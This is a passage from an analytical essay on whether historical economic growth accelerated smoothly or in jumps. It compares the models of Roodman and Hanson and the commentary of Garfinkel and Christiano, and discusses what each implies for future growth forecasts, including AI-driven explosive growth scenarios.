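Garfinkel found a less promising explanation in histories of the Chinese economy, which attribute the rapid growth much more to American crops and larger markets than to new production methods. Estimates vary widely, but in those he cited, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. Population pressure and damage to the land had probably started a decline by the early nineteenth century. Christiano accepted that the rapid growth looked like a blip.

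Population figures can mislead as a measure of economic progress. A curve fitted only to population would show strong acceleration in eighteenth-century China, when people were becoming poorer and technology was barely improving. World population growth in that century includes China's surge, so it overstates how much of the world was moving towards industry.

Differences between countries today, such as the one between North and South Korea, make it plausible that institutions also held China back. But they don't show that the barriers in eighteenth-century Europe fell suddenly.

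### Bursts of growth that faded

Some regions prospered for long periods before their growth faded. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone called these periods efflorescences. Bouscasse and colleagues list ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age among the examples. These episodes fit Garfinkel's picture of premodern surges under a ceiling.

The English estimates suggest that a region could prosper for centuries without any change in how growth worked. In a Malthusian economy, population growth eventually cancels a rise in wages, but in England this response was very weak. Doubling people's incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so after a plague it took somewhere between 116 and 354 years for the population to recover half of its losses. In their model, steady productivity growth eventually multiplies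 wages by

e^(μ/(αγ)),

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ is how strongly population responds to income. With an α of 0.49 and a γ of 0.09, productivity growth of 3% per decade is enough to double wages. If that growth then stops, wages take centuries to fall back.

England between 1600 and 1800 fits this description quite well. Its productivity grew by 2% or 3% per decade, and someone living in 1750 could reasonably have expected the growth to fade as earlier surges had. The jump hypothesis has to explain why it didn't fade, more than why it started, and the falling importance of land is a good candidate explanation. With an α of 0.22, the value this version of the model gives for 1860, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually raise wages about nineteenfold, compared with fourfold at the old value of α.

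The same productivity growth has much larger effects when land matters less, which gives the jump hypothesis some support that doesn't depend on dating a break. But land's importance fell over a century, partly because of coal, which the English had been using in growing amounts since the sixteenth century. The change was large, and there is better evidence that the causes of growth changed than that the change was sudden.

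One commenter under Garfinkel's essay suggested that political division also set Europe apart. Many earlier efflorescences, including those of Rome, the Abbasid caliphate and several Chinese dynasties, followed political unification, which created larger markets. Europe in 1700 was divided among competing states, so different places could try different institutions, and one ruler's mistakes could not stop progress everywhere. This might explain why Europe's growth lasted, but Europe had been divided for centuries before growth sped up, so division alone can't explain the timing.

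### Is a lead of a few centuries just noise?

The same commenter thought that the continuous hypothesis made industrialisation look too inevitable. Someone in the year 500 with excellent data could hardly have predicted an industrial revolution around 1800, and it might have come much later if north-western Europe had been more like China or if the Americas hadn't existed. Garfinkel shared this intuition, but pointed out that random growth allows for a lot of luck. He recalled that when Roodman restarted his model in 10,000 BCE, growth took off before the year 1 in about a quarter of the simulations.

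Christiano gave a similar answer about China. At premodern growth rates, a single plague could set a region back by a couple of centuries. He thought random differences of about 500 years were normal on this scale, so whether Europe or China industrialised first didn't matter much for a model of the whole world.

Another commenter suggested that both sides could be right if continuous acceleration is the underlying trend and historians are explaining one large random departure from it. Chance events can add up to a smooth total. For example, the dates of electricity, modern chemistry and computers depended on particular people and circumstances, yet income per person in the richest countries has grown fairly steadily since industrialisation.

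The reply works, but it makes the continuous hypothesis harder to test. Christiano guessed, without checking, that a forecast made in the year 1000 with Roodman's model would have a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years for the date of industrialisation. Almost any date between 1000 and 3000 would then be unsurprising, so industrialisation around 1800 is very weak evidence for the model. If the model had implied that industrialisation was bound to happen by 2000, Garfinkel would have counted that against it, because it would understate the role of chance.

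Christiano accepted that China's growth in the eighteenth century was a blip, but still thought there was a good chance that China would have been innovating and growing quickly again within another 500 years. Most economic historians Garfinkel had read saw no sign that China was close to an industrial revolution, which is compatible with Christiano's view because 500 years is a much longer time scale. European industrial technology reached China long before 500 years had passed, so nobody can find out what would have happened without it.

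## How much does the answer change forecasts of growth?

World output is growing by about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the usual source of official forecasts, put growth for 2026 at 3.1% in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026). In October it again forecast 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, followed by 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Garfinkel began his research on ancient growth because he wanted to know whether the rate will stay near this level over the next few centuries, rise enormously or fall towards zero.

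### If growth accelerates continuously

Roodman's model, in which growth depends on the size of the economy, implies that world product eventually becomes infinite. When the model starts from the 2019 level of world product, the median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. On the smooth curve that leads to 2047, world product reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level. If it instead grew by 3.1% a year from 2019, it would be about $128 trillion in 2037.

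Roodman didn't take the date literally, since output can't be infinite. His equation assumes that every discovery raises output everywhere at once. Real inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not an enormous expansion. He also tried a version in which the economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human economy tends to be unstable and might spike, plunge or do some of both. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard an infinity in a model as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. If they are right, even continuous acceleration ends in something like a jump.

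The date is also weakened by recent growth, which is less than half as fast as the model predicts. In the smooth version of the equation, each year brings the date of infinite output closer by the ratio of actual to predicted growth, in years. If growth is 3% when the model predicts 7.5%, a year brings the date only 0.4 years closer, so the forecast slips by 0.6 years. If growth averaged 3% between 2019 and 2026, the date has slipped by about four years.

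We could instead keep Roodman's exponent of 0.55 but start from the world's actual growth rate. The table compares the two curves without random variation.

| Growth rate | Year reached on the curve to 2047 | Year reached starting from 3.1% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2011 | 2048 |
| 10% | 2029 | 2066 |
| 30% | 2041 | 2078 |
| Infinite | 2047 | 2084 |

Both columns assume continuous acceleration at the same exponent, yet they are 37 years apart.

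### If growth comes in jumps

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that the transition to it will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how much the doubling time shortens. To get a third example of a transition, he added a mode before hunting, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. In his preferred version of the model, the doubling time halved 7.3 times when hunting began, 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. Halving industry's doubling time of 6.3 years another 7.2 times gives a little over two weeks. The three transitions give a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

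This estimate is less precise than Hanson suggested when he called it "remarkably precise", because two of the three ratios depend on how fast the hunter population grew, which he inferred from three very uncertain population figures. His other version, the plain sum of exponentials, gives doubling times between about three weeks and four years, and its forecasts have been better so far.

Hanson's dates for the next transition vary even more. One method, applied to the preferred version, put the next mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if industry lasts as long as the brain mode did. Another method gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum of exponentials gave dates from 1963 to 2162. The abstract of his final version, from December 2000, says only that history "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

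In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel considered how likely the growth rate is to jump again if it has already jumped twice. He thought the probability should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic extrapolation would give. He didn't set a deadline, so his estimate isn't a forecast for this century.

Someone who accepts both revolutions can still reach very different forecasts of another jump within a century, depending on whether they count doublings of world product or years. World product has doubled fifteen or sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, and two jumps in that period suggest a chance of about 13% per doubling. At today's growth rate a century contains between four and five doublings, so the chance of another jump in that time is about 45%. If they count years instead, two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% per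 century.

Counting past jumps to predict another also assumes that they have something in common. Hanson's idea that each mode needs an economy of a certain size would give them a common cause, and a larger economy might then find another mode. But if farming became possible because the ice age ended, and industry began because Britain had cheap coal and high wages, these two accidents would be very weak evidence about a third. If the supply of transformative inventions is also finite, as one commenter suggested, growth may fade.

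### Why the two forecasts are closer than they look

Roodman pointed out that Hanson's reasoning implies more than one further mode. If the economy started doubling every two weeks, the next revolution could follow within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. If each mode lasts ten doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts 20 weeks, the next lasts less than a day, and all later ones together take only minutes. With an endless series of jumps, the economy therefore reaches infinite size at a finite date, just as it does under hyperbolic growth.

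Hanson expected physical limits to stop the series of growth modes. Even if the next mode had a "slow" doubling time of two years and ran for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode of economic growth in his model, it would last only forty years. *A note on historical economic growth* says that both accounts imply a dramatic acceleration this century and fundamental limits not long afterwards, though on some of Hanson's dates this could take until the twenty-second century. According to the same essay, there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, so the case for an explosion would be somewhat weaker if it rested on them alone.

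Christiano drew a much weaker conclusion from history than either extrapolation suggests. Asked whether growth would take off soon, he answered from the historical record "maybe, maybe not", and he couldn't see how conceding every disputed point would change that. He still thought renewed acceleration was the single most likely outcome, and equally so if growth comes in revolutions. But he mainly concluded from the record that he shouldn't assume the future will resemble the recent past, and should look at what is happening in technology instead.

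This seems right about the two extrapolations, but it understates how much the hypotheses differ as people hold them. Continuous acceleration includes a reason for growth to speed up again, while the claim that industrialisation was a phase change does not include one on its own. Someone who thinks such a change happened only once can reasonably expect future growth to be much like the last century's. Garfinkel concluded that his findings gave less reason to expect an explosion, even though he put the odds of another jump above one half.

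### How much warning would there be?

On the second curve in the table, growth takes about 22 years to rise from 3.1% to 5% and another 18 to reach 10%. Governments and forecasters would see decades of unusual growth figures. Random shocks could shorten or lengthen this period, but a return to steady acceleration would probably show in aggregate output figures long before output exploded.

In Hanson's version, there would be almost no warning. In his illustration, the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. Growth of 3.1% would become about 3.3%, a smaller change than the difference between the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026. Within six years the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson assumed a gradual transition, with the same low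 power that made industrialisation take centuries, but it would still be quick because the new mode grows so fast.

A jump can be more gradual than this. Garfinkel's transition took a few centuries, and British growth took roughly two centuries to speed up. A third transition at that speed would give as much warning as continuous acceleration.

Christiano suggested that AI could produce a fairly quick change by the mechanism he proposed for farming, in which a small sector grows much faster than the rest of the economy. If an automated sector doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to total growth when it reaches a tenth of output, and 10 points a year or two later.

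By the same arithmetic, if the sector doubles every two years and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the sector's share was only 1% about seven and a half years before it reached 10%. At 1%, it added less than half a percentage point to growth, which anyone watching only world product could mistake for an ordinary good year. The warning sign would be the sector's own growth rate. Christiano still thought a very sudden takeoff unlikely, partly because automated and ordinary production depend on each other.

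### What the slowdown since 1960 implies

World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which neither Roodman's model nor Hanson's predicted. That doesn't settle what the slowdown implies about future growth.

Someone who believes in continuous acceleration can treat the current slowdown as a pause. Roodman noted that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but he wasn't confident that this one will. Poor countries such as China have raised world growth by catching up with rich ones, but catching up can't go on forever, and new ideas may be getting harder to find. He thought it hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a pause lasting a century.

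Roodman's equation probably understates the chance that the pause will continue, because even after several slow decades it predicts an immediate return to the growth rate that the size of the economy implies. Christiano thought a stagnant doubling is more likely to be followed by another, so he put the chance of continued stagnation higher now than the long-run record alone would suggest.

The slowdown should change the forecasts of people who believe in continuous acceleration more than those of people who believe in jumps. In the continuous model, slower growth today directly delays the explosion. Jumps can be modeled in two ways. If each era follows an S-curve, industrial growth is fading as farming growth did, and the next acceleration won't come until there is a breakthrough. If each era has a roughly constant growth rate, slow decades are mostly noise. Slower growth today doesn't make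 a later jump much less likely in either case.

### AI and the use of history in recent forecasts

Hanson noted in 2000 that some observers expected computers to replace most human labour from about the mid-2020s, and that computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years. Roodman called AI the most plausible channel for another explosion. Neither derived these ideas from the growth record, which contains no information about what might cause the next acceleration.

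*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that overall research effort would grow far faster once AI's contribution rivals that of people. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. The faster growth would be enough for a century of technical progress in under ten years, and an industrial explosion would probably follow. This reasoning has the same structure as Christiano's argument about an automated sector, and it works equally well whether growth before 1800 was smooth or stepped.

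Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but expect output to respond with long delays. They consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%. The forecasts they dispute include 10% to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their claim is about timing and leaves open what might happen by 2080, so it is compatible with the slower curve in the table, on which world growth reaches only about 4% by 2040.

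Anthropic's growth scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4% a year. Leam (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, compares the highest with the growth that transformed China over a quarter of a century. Leam objects that economists studying AI mostly ask how much more it will let people produce, and seldom what people will want the extra output for.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. Because direct evidence on AI's largest possible effects is scarce, it bases one scenario on past industrial revolutions, and growth per person in that scenario becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Like Hanson, it treats revolutions as repeatable events of roughly known size. But Hanson's ratios are around 150 or more because he compared whole eras, while the climate study counts three industrial revolutions, including the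 digital one after 1970, so the forecast depends far more on which events count as revolutions than on whether growth jumps.

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) argues that the industrial revolution is a weaker precedent than it looks. British growth per person rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% between 1850 and 1913. But growth varied so much from year to year at the start of the industrial revolution that single years at ten times the long-run average were fairly common. They are much rarer today. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration relative to the normal yearly variation. Because growth varies less now, an equivalent acceleration would be a smaller rise in percentage points, and Clancy finds that it would bring growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

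This is a fair warning against quoting "fifteenfold" as if the starting rate didn't matter, but it is less convincing as an upper limit. A good harvest could produce a year of fast growth in 1650, but nobody then had seen such growth last for sixty years, which is what later made people rich. Yearly variation is also weak evidence about whether a new source of growth exists.

Disagreement about AI's effects may depend more on people's prior beliefs than on AI itself. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists stay far apart, even when paid to find common ground, because they start with different beliefs. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the disagreement partly to assumptions about the shape of technological history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve,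 but successive S-curves add up to endless exponential growth. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole sequence is itself one large S-curve, and we have seen only its middle. In Kurzweil's view, they differ only over how long the levelling off will take.

Fisher and Severini regard such questions as beyond scientific proof, but some of the forecasts have clearly failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, and von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 has also passed. Forecasts based on S-curves have failed too. Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

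Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* includes an argument that doesn't require choosing a curve to fit past growth. Even if we trust neither the models that explain why growth sped up over the long term nor those that explain why it has been roughly constant since 1900, we know that growth has increased greatly over history. That alone justifies giving explosive growth some probability. This "ignorance perspective" is close to Christiano's "maybe, maybe not", and people on either side of the dispute about the past could adopt it.
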